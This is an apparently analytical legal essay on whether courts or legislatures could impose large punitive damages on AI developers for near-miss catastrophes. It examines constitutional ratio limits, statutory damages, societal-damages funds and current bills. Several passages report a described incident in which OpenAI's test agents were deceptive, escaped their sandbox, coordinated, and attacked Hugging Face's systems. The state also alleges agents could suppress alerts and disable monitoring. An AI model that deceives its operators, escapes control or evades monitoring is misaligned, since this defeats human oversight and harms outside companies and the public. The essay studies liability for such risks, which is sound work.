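On the public evidence, the five factors give only moderate support for a larger multiple. The harm was not physical. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. There is no sign that OpenAI exploited anyone's financial weakness. The agents were deceptive, but OpenAI did not tell them to be, and the parties to the lawsuit dispute whether OpenAI itself deceived the public. Repetition is the strongest factor, especially if the company knew about earlier escapes and kept running similar tests.

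### What would show that OpenAI was reckless?

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference is crucial for punitive damages because missing an alert may be careless, but understanding it and carrying on may be reckless.

The most useful evidence would be the messages and meeting notes from late May to early July. They might show whether anyone with authority over the tests knew about the escapes, and whether that person realized the agents could attack other companies as well as reach the internet. Under California's rule, the plaintiff would have to show that an officer, director or managing agent had that knowledge or approved the conduct.

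OpenAI's conduct also looks worse if it could easily have switched on its production guardrails. But a company may have a good reason to test a model without its usual protections, such as learning what the model could do if they failed. A jury would need to know whether OpenAI could have monitored the agents without spoiling the experiment.

Jurors may not make these distinctions carefully. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat even an AI system's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would help plaintiffs at trial, but a reviewing court would still judge for itself how blameworthy the company was.

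California's lawsuit is unlikely to settle these questions for Weil's proposal. The state is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, and could win the unfair competition claim without proving recklessness. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could try to count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum, but these would still be statutory penalties, not punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

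Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but it might not have a good tort claim. Ramakrishnan considers a very similar case, in which a malfunctioning AI system repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company must spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. In his view, existing tort law does not compensate the company for those costs, so a court would have to recognize a new duty of care. Until courts do, some near misses may produce no compensatory damages and therefore no punitive damages.

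The Hugging Face incident may matter more for the next case. OpenAI now knows that its agents can escape, coordinate and attack outsiders. Boone also reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a similar failure later injured people, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it.

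### Would punishing known risks discourage companies from looking for them?

Each warning a company records could later help a plaintiff prove recklessness. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a reason not to investigate their systems too closely or disclose what they find. Careful testing can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but the results can also help plaintiffs prove that the system caused their injuries and that the developer knew the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages.

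Other industries have the same problem, but Ramakrishnan thinks it may be worse in AI. Regulators can require car makers and chemical companies to test their products or report hazards, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development. The public also depends heavily on AI companies to discover the risks, because they have most of the relevant expertise and the best access to their own systems.

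If disclosure is voluntary and plaintiffs can use it to seek billions of dollars, companies may disclose less. California's complaint after the Hugging Face attack relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, including the figure of 80 incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. METR acknowledged that its investigation might make developers less willing to invite outside researchers in after a serious incident. It said this concern affected some judgments during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

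Weil's plan to drop the recklessness requirement could help here. Suppose $20 million of testing would reveal a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is a 10 percent chance of a near miss that would lead to a $2 billion punitive award. If courts punish only known risks, a developer that tests the system and releases it anyway faces an expected punitive cost of $200 million, while one that never tests may face none. If courts also punish risks the developer should have discovered, the expected cost is $200 million either way, and testing is worthwhile if it leads to a fix that costs less than $180 million.

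This creates a difficult choice for Weil. Awards for knowing recklessness have the best chance of surviving under the first guidepost, but they also give developers the strongest reason to stay ignorant. Making awards independent of knowledge would reduce that incentive, but the awards would be harder to defend as punishment. Courts can partly avoid the choice by treating deliberate ignorance as recklessness. For example, a developer that saw its agents escape in May and chose not to find out why would struggle to argue in July that it didn't know enough to worry.

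Dropping the requirement would also have a drawback. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs already have a reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can increase their damages. In several suits over suicides, for instance, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market and cut short its safety testing. If a punitive award depended only on the size of the risk, plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how executives made their decisions, and the public might learn less about those decisions.

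Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem either, because evidence of wrongdoing would still tend to increase damages and developers would still want to avoid creating evidence that their systems cause harm. He suggests that legislatures make a developer pay extra damages if it injures someone and failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. That would punish concealment or willful ignorance, which fits the reprehensibility guidepost better than punishing a company for the risk it measured. The regulation he favors would go further and require developers to investigate their systems under independent supervision.

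## Would a statute protect such awards from being cut?

The first three arguments would require judges to stretch rules they developed for juries. A legislature could instead pass a law, before any accident, making developers pay for the catastrophes they risk. Developers would then have fair notice of the penalty, and courts would owe some deference to the legislature's judgment of how serious the conduct is.

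How much a statute would protect an award depends on how it sets the amount. Courts have upheld awards of more than a hundred times the harm, and in one case perhaps 1,500 times, when the law specified the possible sums in advance. They have given much less protection to a large award that merely fell within a general cap, and have questioned a fixed penalty that added up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

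### What would a statute change?

Weil would rather rely on legislatures than courts, partly because of timing. Judges can decide only the cases in front of them, so no court can promise in advance how it will treat the first near miss. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that if AI capabilities jump very quickly, the early cases may not finish in time to make developers more careful. A legislature can announce the rule before any case arises, and can limit it to AI.

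Weil also thinks a statute would answer much of the constitutional objection. He told AXRP that putting companies on notice "might accomplish a lot of the due process notice function", and he was not convinced any constitutional barrier would remain.

The notice argument is easy to see in *Gore*, where the statutory penalty was at most $2,000. Under a law based on Weil's proposal, a developer would at least know that a near miss could cost it far more than the injuries it caused.

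The deference argument relies on the third guidepost, comparable penalties. In *Gore*, the Supreme Court told reviewing courts to give "substantial deference" to legislatures' views about the right punishment. Comparing an award to statutory penalties usually hurts plaintiffs. Utah's $10,000 fine for fraud, for example, made the Campbells' $145 million award look extravagant. But if a legislature had set a very large penalty for risking a catastrophe, the comparison would help the patients in Weil's clinical trial.

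A statute gives notice only to developers who release systems after it takes effect. A court can defer to the legislature's judgment only if the legislature made one. If the statute left the jury to estimate the risk and set damages based on it, the jury would still be making the most important decision.

### A $75 penalty for a 66-cent overcharge

In June 1915, a railroad in Arkansas overcharged two sisters 66 cents each. State law let overcharged passengers recover a penalty of $50 to $300, and each sister won $75, about 114 times the overcharge.

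In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919), which is unrelated to the tobacco case of the same name, the railroad argued that the penalty had to be proportionate to the sisters' losses. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a statutory penalty violates due process only if it is so severe that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Because the penalty punished a violation of public law, the legislature could fit it to "the public wrong rather than the private injury". The Court upheld the whole penalty range, although the $300 maximum would have been about 455 times the overcharge.

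That last phrase is probably the most useful one for Weil in any Supreme Court decision. It seems to let a legislature base a private plaintiff's award on the danger to the public, which the 2007 tobacco decision stops a jury from doing on its own. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial is 200 times the patients' injuries, but it equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so a court that compared the award with the public wrong would find no disproportion.

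The railroad case still differs greatly from one involving a $2 billion award. The justices stressed the "numberless opportunities" a railroad had to overcharge people, and a small penalty on each ticket made sense because few passengers would sue over 66 cents. A leading AI developer releases a few major models a year, and one award under Weil's formula could cost it more than the railroad would have paid for millions of overcharges.

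### File-sharing awards far above nine to one

Federal appeals courts still use the 1919 test. Jammie Thomas-Rasset shared music online without permission, and record companies sued her over 24 songs. The Copyright Act lets a jury award $750 to $150,000 for each work a defendant willfully copies, without proof of the owner's losses. Three juries in her case awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. The trial judge decided that due process allowed no more than $54,000, or three times the statutory minimum.

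The companies appealed but asked only for the first jury's $222,000, for tactical reasons. They won in the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012). The judges gave three reasons for not applying the *Gore* guideposts:

- The statute had already told people how much they might have to pay.
- Comparing the award with actual harm makes no sense when the purpose of statutory damages is to cover harm that is hard or impossible to calculate.
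- Comparing the award with the civil penalty makes no sense either, because the award is the civil penalty.

The court also rejected the trial judge's limit of three times the minimum. Many statutes provide for triple damages, but the judges regarded those as choices Congress had made in other areas of law, which did not bind it when it wrote the copyright statute. This helps Weil, because in *Campbell* the Supreme Court used the long history of double and triple damages to support low ratios.

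The next year the First Circuit upheld an even larger award in *Sony BMG Music Entm't v. Tenenbaum*. Joel Tenenbaum owed $675,000 for sharing 30 songs. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Tenenbaum put the actual harm at $450, which would make the ratio 1,500 to 1. The court applied the 1919 test because the jury had awarded statutory damages, and explained that *Gore* governs punitive damages.

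So a legislature might do better to call Weil's award statutory damages. But a new name would not be enough, because the Eighth Circuit's reasons depended on what the statute did. Its first reason supports Weil's award only if the statute tells developers roughly what they will owe. Its second reason, that the harm is hard to measure, helps only in part. Nobody can measure the public's exposure to a catastrophe precisely, but a court can measure the patients' injuries fairly easily and could still compare the award with them.

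The judges also said that the total award mattered, not just the amount per song. Thomas-Rasset had pointed out that at $9,250 a song, she would have owed $9.25 million if the companies had sued over 1,000 songs. The court did not say whether that would be constitutional, because it could consider a multimillion-dollar award when a jury returned one.

### Why did one statutory cap protect an award and another fail?

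Some statutes authorize ordinary punitive damages and cap them. In *Arizona v. ASARCO* (2014), a jury found that a mining company had allowed the sexual harassment of an employee, Angela Aguilar. It awarded her $1 in nominal damages, a token sum for a violation with no proven loss, and $868,750 in punitive damages. Federal employment law capped the award at $300,000. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the full $300,000.

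The punitive award was 300,000 times the other damages, but that ratio means little because the other damages were a token dollar. The judges put more weight on the statute. Congress had specified how blameworthy an employer must be before a jury could award punitive damages, and it had limited the amount. The statute therefore gave the company notice and left less for a court to correct.

Wisconsin's cap gave the plaintiff much less protection in *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020). Tata's employees had improperly downloaded confidential documents from Epic, which makes software for health records. The trial judge left Epic with $140 million in compensatory damages. Wisconsin limits most punitive awards to twice the compensatory damages, so the judge cut Epic's punitive award from $700 million to $280 million. The Seventh Circuit cut it again, to $140 million, holding that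 due process allowed no more than a 1-to-1 ratio even though the award complied with the state's cap.

The two decisions may be reconcilable because the legislatures had decided different things. Congress had considered a particular kind of wrong and set a modest dollar limit on the punishment. Wisconsin had adopted a general cap for many kinds of lawsuits, which gave the court little guidance on how much Tata deserved to pay. The amounts were also vastly different. Weil's statute could resemble the one in *ASARCO* if it dealt specifically with catastrophic AI risk, but the $2 billion award would be about seven times the award the Seventh Circuit cut.

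*Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) shows that a statute may not protect an award from being cut even if it gives exact notice of the damages. ViSalus made 1,850,440 illegal robocalls. Federal law set damages of at least $500 per call, so the company owed a class of consumers $925,220,000, a total it could have calculated in advance. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each call is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to review the total under the 1919 test.

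The court left open whether $925 million was too much and told the trial judge to consider factors such as how culpable the company was and whether its violations were serious or technical. A developer that knowingly risked thousands of deaths would look worse on both factors than a company making sales calls. But the award that got ViSalus a second hearing was less than half of what Weil's developer would owe.

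### A known sum or a jury's estimate?

The railroad from the 1919 case had won an earlier one, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Wynn* (1912). A 1907 Arkansas law gave railroads 30 days to pay for livestock their trains killed or injured. Railroads that missed the deadline owed double damages and the owner's attorney's fee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state violates due process if it imposes heavy penalties on companies for refusing extravagant demands.

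Two years later, in *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Company v. Polt*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected another double-damages law. The justices thought it unfair that a company had to "guess rightly what a jury will find, or pay double". A developer under Weil's formula would also have to guess what probability of catastrophe a jury will find. The comparison is imperfect because those railroads faced a penalty for refusing to overpay, while a developer can lower its expected bill by making the system safer. But both cases show that a legislature can't make an unfair penalty constitutional by announcing it.

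The table gives four ways a statute could set the award for the 100 patients in the clinical trial.

| How the statute sets the amount | Total award | What the developer knows at release | Does the amount track the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury estimates the expected harm from a catastrophe | $200 million to $20 billion, if the experts' estimates differ a hundredfold | Only the method | Yes, if the jury estimates it well |
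| The jury chooses $100,000 to $20 million per injured person | $10 million to $2 billion | The range per person | Only if the jury uses the range that way |
| $1 million per injured person | $100 million | The price of each injury | No |
| $1 trillion multiplied by the risk that an official evaluator recorded before release | $2 billion at a 0.2 percent risk | The exact total | As well as the evaluator's estimate does |

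The first design, Weil's formula, provides the least notice. The second is more like the Copyright Act, whose maximum for willful copying is also 200 times the minimum. Courts would probably be more likely to apply the 1919 test to this design, but it might not make awards very predictable. Two of Thomas-Rasset's juries heard much the same evidence, and one awarded nearly nine times as much per song as the other. The third design is the easiest to defend, at a ratio of only 10 to 1, but a developer would pay the same whether it had risked a thousand deaths or a billion.

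The fourth design is the best compromise, since the developer would know the price before deciding whether to release the system. But *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that liability works well when people disagree about the risks, because nobody has to settle the disagreement in advance. The fourth design would lose that advantage because it needs an official estimate of the risk, and an agency that set the estimate too low would leave developers with too little reason to be careful.

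Weil could reply that having an evaluator set a price is more flexible than requiring a list of precautions, because the developer can still choose how to reduce the risk. That seems right, but the legislature would then need evaluators it trusted to set a price of billions of dollars for a model.

### What should the statute include?

The most valuable provision would be a way for developers to learn the likely penalty before they release a system. Several others would also make an award easier to defend:

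- A fixed value for the catastrophe. If the statute specified $10 million per death, the experts would have less to argue about.
- A chance to challenge the risk estimate in court before any penalty applies. In the 1919 case, the justices noted that the railroad could have contested the official fare first, and that a court could have suspended the penalties in the meantime.
- A clear definition of a near miss. The award might apply only if a system deceived its operators or escaped their control, for example, and then injured someone.
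- Separate ranges for careful and reckless developers. The Copyright Act sets a maximum of $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement and $150,000 if it is willful. A similar scale would let Weil reach developers that were not reckless without treating them as the worst offenders.
- A limit on the total for each release, with credit for awards the developer has already paid. This would address both the Ninth Circuit's concern about totals and the danger of several juries charging for the same risk.
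- Findings that explain why the penalty is so large. A court is more likely to defer if the legislature has said that it is pricing a danger to the public, and has shown how it chose the price.
- A public penalty of similar size. If the state could fine a developer only $5 million for the same conduct, the third guidepost would count against a $2 billion private award.

The statute could also send part of the money to a public fund. It should probably require developers to carry insurance, which courts can't order on their own. Weil wants the required coverage to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to price the risk before release, and its premium would give the developer some warning of what a jury might find.

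### Congress or a single state?

A state could act first, and Weil told AXRP that getting even one state to change its law would be worth a lot. He also said that many state legislators were afraid of antagonizing the technology companies.

A state law would have to comply with *Gore*'s rule against imposing one state's policy on the others. Suppose a court let each state count only the danger to its own residents, and the catastrophe threatened all 340 million Americans equally. Rhode Island, with about 1.1 million people, could then impose only about $6.5 million of the $2 billion. That is less than the patients' compensatory damages, so the ratio would be constitutional, but the award would hardly affect a large developer. California could impose about $230 million, a ratio of 23 to 1. It might be able to impose more if the developer made its release decision in California, since a state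 has a stronger interest in punishing conduct within its borders.

Congress could base awards on the danger to the whole country, and could send every claim over the same release to one federal court so that the developer paid for the risk only once. But due process limits Congress too. The courts in the file-sharing cases reviewed an act of Congress under the same test that the Supreme Court had applied to Arkansas's railroad law.

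Congress can also override state laws, and some current proposals would do so. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of a bipartisan House draft released in June, lists federal preemption among the draft's key provisions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws. Weil wants any federal safety law to include a savings clause, a provision that preserves state tort claims. Without one, federal law could override even an ideal state statute.

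### Does any current bill authorize these awards?

None of the main US proposals published by mid-October 2026 appears to authorize punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen. This conclusion is firm for the model bill below but more tentative for the newest proposals in Congress, whose length could make a short damages clause easy to miss.

The model bill is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It is written for state legislatures and would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but only after the harm has occurred. The main thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so Weil's 100 sick patients would not qualify.

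The bill has no punitive damages clause, although it would leave existing tort claims in place. It might even make Weil's awards harder to defend, because it would cap civil penalties at $5 million per violation, except when critical infrastructure is involved. A developer facing a $2 billion award for a near miss could argue that the legislature had set the penalty for an actual catastrophe at a tiny fraction of that amount.

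Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. He describes a case in which a system told to start an internet business steals people's identities instead. Under the bill, the victims could recover their losses without showing what the developer should have done differently. Weil's account does not mention punitive damages, but Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which he would present them as part of his framework.

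Several bills in Congress would also make it easier to sue over harm that has occurred. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability among the possible grounds.

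After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

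These proposals could matter to Weil even if they never mention near misses, because they could let a company in Hugging Face's position sue where existing tort law may not. But a right to sue does not determine how much a jury may award for the danger to everyone else.

The main Senate negotiations have focused on government enforcement. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that the proposal would create a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could also try to block a model's release, with federal courts involved. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法*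 (2026), adds that President Trump said existing powers were sufficient, suggesting he would not sign new rules.

A power to block releases could help plaintiffs under the third guidepost. In the bedbug case, Posner counted the possible loss of the hotel's license, and losing the right to sell a leading AI model could cost a developer billions. The AI Kill Switch Act would support a similar argument. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office.

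Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate draft, which shows how a fixed penalty might look. It would fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day if they don't take part in mandatory federal evaluations. A developer can easily predict that cost, but at the minimum rate the fines would take about five and a half years to reach $2 billion. They also punish the refusal to be evaluated, regardless of the size of the risk.

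Other bills would reduce liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over severe events, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers would qualify if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The victims of a smaller near miss could still sue. But Weil's clinical trial, with 100 seriously ill patients, might just reach the threshold, and the bill could then protect the developer even from the patients' claims. In either case, the developer would have a good argument that it should not pay for risking a disaster if the law would protect it when the disaster happened.

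A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers conditional immunity when licensed professionals use their products. PYMNTS reports that to qualify, a developer would have to publish the system's key design specifications and a model card, which is a document describing the system. Since the bill covers physicians, a developer might claim immunity in a case like Weil's clinical trial, and there could then be no compensatory damages for a punitive award to multiply.

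## Could the award be redesigned to lower the ratio or avoid it?

Weil's $2 billion award looks extreme because a court would compare it with $10 million in injuries. A legislature, and in some cases a court, could change that comparison by treating part of the award as compensation for wider harm, raising the compensation for each death, charging a small fixed multiple of ordinary losses, or letting the state collect the money as a penalty.

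All four changes would help with the ratio. But compensation can grow only if someone has suffered a loss, and with a small multiple the defendant would pay very little for the catastrophic risk. A state penalty avoids the ratio but is subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

### Treating part of the award as compensation

In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, law professor Catherine Sharkey (2003) argues that juries often use punitive damages to make a company pay for harm to people outside the lawsuit, even though the plaintiff keeps the money. She proposes awarding damages for that harm separately. The jury would first compensate the plaintiff, then set "societal damages" to compensate other people the defendant had harmed. Any sum meant to punish the defendant would be added to these.

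One of Sharkey's examples shows how much this could change the ratio. New York City jail staff illegally strip-searched Debra Ciraolo under a policy that the city had applied to about 65,000 people. The jury awarded her $19,645 in compensatory damages. If everyone else had suffered the same loss, the total would be nearly $1.3 billion. Awarding that sum to Ciraolo alone as punitive damages would produce a ratio of about 65,000 to 1, but the same sum would not be punitive if it were awarded as compensation for all 65,000 people.

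The 2007 rule against punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties came four years after Sharkey's article. Societal damages may survive the rule because they are compensation, not punishment. But the Supreme Court also worried that a defendant can't answer the claims of absent people. Sharkey proposes a second phase of the trial, with protections like those in a class action. The other victims could collect from a fund or opt out and sue for themselves, and the defendant would get credit for what it had paid. That seems a good answer when a court can identify the victims, as it could from the jail's records.

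Sharkey's approach is a much weaker answer for a catastrophe that never happened, because Sharkey wants to compensate "real and identifiable" losses and the people an AI disaster would have killed are still alive.

The best argument for including them concerns people Sharkey calls quasi-plaintiffs, whom the defendant harmed too slightly for them to sue. In one case, a woman who worked at a Nebraska truck stop sued over a coworker's sexual harassment, and the evidence showed that he had targeted four other women. Sharkey suggests that the jury could have assessed their harm as well, whether or not they had claims of their own. She compares this to an injunction, where one person with a valid claim can win an order that protects everyone.

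The four women had experienced the harassment, while most people exposed to a 0.2 percent risk of AI catastrophe would never have known about it. That difference weakens any argument by a plaintiff that the two groups are in a similar position. Sharkey admits that even her version is "far more controversial" than paying people who could have sued. Extending it to millions of people who lost nothing would turn compensation into a charge for risk, and courts already have difficulty with Weil's award for that reason.

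Societal damages could still cover the real costs of a near miss. In the clinical trial, these might include the losses of patients who never sued and the cost of emergency measures to contain the system. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, they might include what companies spent on investigations, which they may not be able to recover under existing tort law. Suppose these costs came to $90 million in the clinical trial. If the court added them to the patients' $10 million when calculating the ratio, a nine-to-one limit would allow $900 million in punitive damages instead of $90 million. A developer would object that the ratio should count only harm to the plaintiffs, and would have a good basis for that objection in *Williams*.

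### What happened when Iowa and Ohio redirected the money?

Some states already send part of a punitive award to someone other than the plaintiff. Sharkey counted eight states with such laws in 2003. Legislators mainly wanted to discourage lawsuits, reduce plaintiffs' windfalls or raise revenue, and none of the laws was designed to compensate other victims.

In Iowa, the jury decides whether the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff. If so, the plaintiff keeps all the punitive damages. Otherwise, the plaintiff gets at most a quarter, and the rest goes to a fund for legal help for the poor or insurance assistance. Most near misses would probably fall under the one-quarter limit, because a developer that releases a dangerous system has not aimed its conduct at the particular people it injures.

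Kevin Wilson's case shows how the law works. Wilson hurt his back working for IBP, a large meat producer, and a company nurse implied to his doctor that he was faking. The nurse had made similar remarks about other injured workers, and IBP rewarded managers for keeping lost workdays down. Wilson sued for slander and won $4,000 in compensatory damages and $15 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $100,000, but the Iowa Supreme Court set it at $2 million. Wilson received $500,000, and the rest went to the fund after lawyers' fees.

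The fund did not lower the ratio, which was still 500 to 1. The amounts, $4,000 and $2 million, happened to be the same as in *Gore*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided that year. The Iowa court justified the award partly by the danger to other workers, but none of the money went specifically to them. After *Campbell* and *Williams*, a court would have difficulty approving that award.

Ohio's highest court went further and created a fund without a statute authorizing it. An insurer had wrongly refused to pay for a woman's cancer treatment, and after her death a jury awarded her husband $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $49 million in punitive damages. In 2002 the court cut the punitive award to $30 million, which was still 12 times the compensatory damages. It gave the husband $10 million and sent the rest, after lawyers' fees, to a cancer research fund at Ohio State University.

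Weil's idea of an AI safety fund resembles the Ohio fund, because the money would go toward the problem the lawsuit exposed. The fund would also make the patients' windfall easier to defend. Under Iowa's percentages, each patient in the clinical trial could keep up to $5 million of the $20 million, which should still make suing worthwhile. But the developer would pay the same $2 billion, and none of the guideposts depends on who receives the money.

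An AI safety fund would also be hard to describe as compensation, since it would pay to prevent future harm instead of repaying past losses. Sharkey compares the broadest kind of societal damages to a pollution tax. When Alabama's highest court tried to send half of all future punitive awards to the state treasury, two dissenting judges objected that only the legislature could raise revenue. That objection would not apply to a fund created by statute.

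Lawyers could also create a fund through a settlement, one of the possible methods included in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021). A judge would then have no jury award to cut. But a developer that expected the courts to limit punitive damages to $90 million would have little reason to agree to pay $2 billion into a fund.

### When does a public share become a fine?

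Sending the money to the government could create a new constitutional problem by bringing the award under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Under *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the ban does not cover most private lawsuits, but in that case one company had sued another and the government had no claim to the money. Sharkey explains that the justices thought the ban was mainly about governments abusing their power to prosecute, and that they noted Vermont had not used the lawsuit to raise revenue.

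A state entitled to three-quarters of a punitive award profits when juries award more. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines applies when a government recovers punitive damages in a civil case.

Lower courts have disagreed. In 1990 a federal judge in Georgia struck down a law that sent 75 percent of punitive damages in product liability cases to the state treasury, partly because it violated the ban on excessive fines. Three years later Georgia's supreme court upheld the law. Missouri's supreme court also rejected an excessive-fines challenge to its state's law, which gives the state half the award but does not let it take part in the lawsuit. Iowa's supreme court has emphasized that the state's fund is separate from the treasury and can spend the money only on specified purposes.

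The ban may not add much to the limits that already apply. In *Cooper Industries*, Oregon was due 60 percent of the punitive damages. In *Campbell*, Utah's attorney general wrote to the couple's lawyers to claim half of the $145 million. The Supreme Court decided both cases under due process, and Sharkey doubts that reviewing the awards as fines would have been very different.

In a 1998 forfeiture case, the Court said a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. That test could suit Weil's proposal better than the ratio, because risking thousands of lives is a grave offense even if the plaintiffs' injuries are small. But a public share would not exempt the award from the *Gore* guideposts, so the developer would have two constitutional arguments instead of one. A legislature could weaken the excessive-fines argument by keeping the money out of the general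 treasury and the state out of the lawsuit.

Sharkey thinks societal damages avoid the problem because they compensate for losses and the state has no direct interest in them. This argument works for a fund that pays injured coworkers, but much less well for an AI safety fund that receives $2 billion for a disaster that didn't happen.

### Paying more for each death

The ratio would also fall if wrongful-death damages included what a life was worth to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that tort law should make this change anyway, but that it matters more for catastrophic risk.

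Suppose the 100 patients in the clinical trial had died and the punitive award was still $2 billion. The table shows the effect of valuing each life at $1 million or at the roughly $10 million that regulators use.

| Value of each life | Compensatory damages | Ratio of a $2 billion punitive award | Punitive damages allowed at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | 20 to 1 | $900 million |
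| $10 million | $1 billion | 2 to 1 | The full $2 billion |

A value of about $2.2 million would be enough to bring the ratio down to nine to one. The reform also has a legal advantage over the other redesigns, because the *Gore* guideposts limit punitive damages, not compensation, and death is a real loss to the person who dies.

But the first row of the table values actual and hypothetical deaths differently. The $2 billion comes from 200 expected deaths at $10 million each, while the compensation counts the 100 actual deaths at only $1 million each. A developer could fairly ask why a death that didn't happen should cost ten times as much as one that did. If the court used $1 million for both, the punitive award would be $200 million and the ratio would be 2 to 1, the same as in the second row. When the court values all lives equally, the ratio is simply

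expected deaths ÷ actual deaths

The reform would therefore remove an inconsistency and raise the total payment, but it could not change how small the accident was relative to the risk. If only one patient had died, the ratio would be 200 to 1 whatever value was placed on a life. If 100 had died and the risk was a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the ratio would be 80 to 1. If the AI system had only stolen money, the reform would not change the compensation.

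Larger compensation could also lead a court to allow a smaller multiple. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court suggested a 1-to-1 limit when compensatory damages are substantial, as $1 billion certainly is, so the punitive award might be only $1 billion. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total, twice what it would owe at $1 million a life and a nine-to-one ratio.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Weil told AXRP that the values courts use in tort cases tend to be only "a little bit lower" than the regulators' figure. If so, many fatal cases are already closer to the second row than the first.

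### Charging a multiple of ordinary losses

A legislature could ignore the catastrophe when calculating the award and make developers pay, say, five times the harm from every ordinary accident. Antitrust law already makes companies pay triple damages.

Some economic work supports this. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model products that work partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. Either the user or the AI can cause an accident that hurts someone else, and the AI may also create an extreme risk of harm so large that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. Chen and Hua find that holding the company liable for more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can make society better off, even if it is bad for research and development, because it discourages the company from giving the product too much autonomy.

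Suppose, for example, that giving a product more autonomy would earn the company $30 million but add $10 million in ordinary accident losses and $40 million in expected harm from a catastrophe. Society would lose $20 million overall. A company that paid only for ordinary accidents would gain $20 million, so it would go ahead. If it had to pay five times the ordinary losses, it would owe $50 million and leave out the extra autonomy.

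The extra payment in this example is four times the actual harm. A court would probably accept that ratio, since it is well within single digits and the statute would state it in advance. The jury would not have to estimate the risk of catastrophe or count anyone outside the lawsuit.

However, the company's bill depends only on ordinary accidents. Suppose it went ahead anyway because the extra autonomy earned more than expected, and could then halve the risk of catastrophe for $5 million without affecting ordinary accidents. This would prevent $20 million in expected harm, but the company would still owe $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to pay for the fix. But it would spend $20 million to halve the ordinary accidents, because that would save it $25 million in damages, even though those accidents cause only $5 million in harm.

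Chen and Hua find a similar limit. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and the right research when that research reduces the AI's general risk, but it can't do so fully when the research targets extreme risk. In a later version of the abstract, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better than liability, which is close to Ramakrishnan's view.

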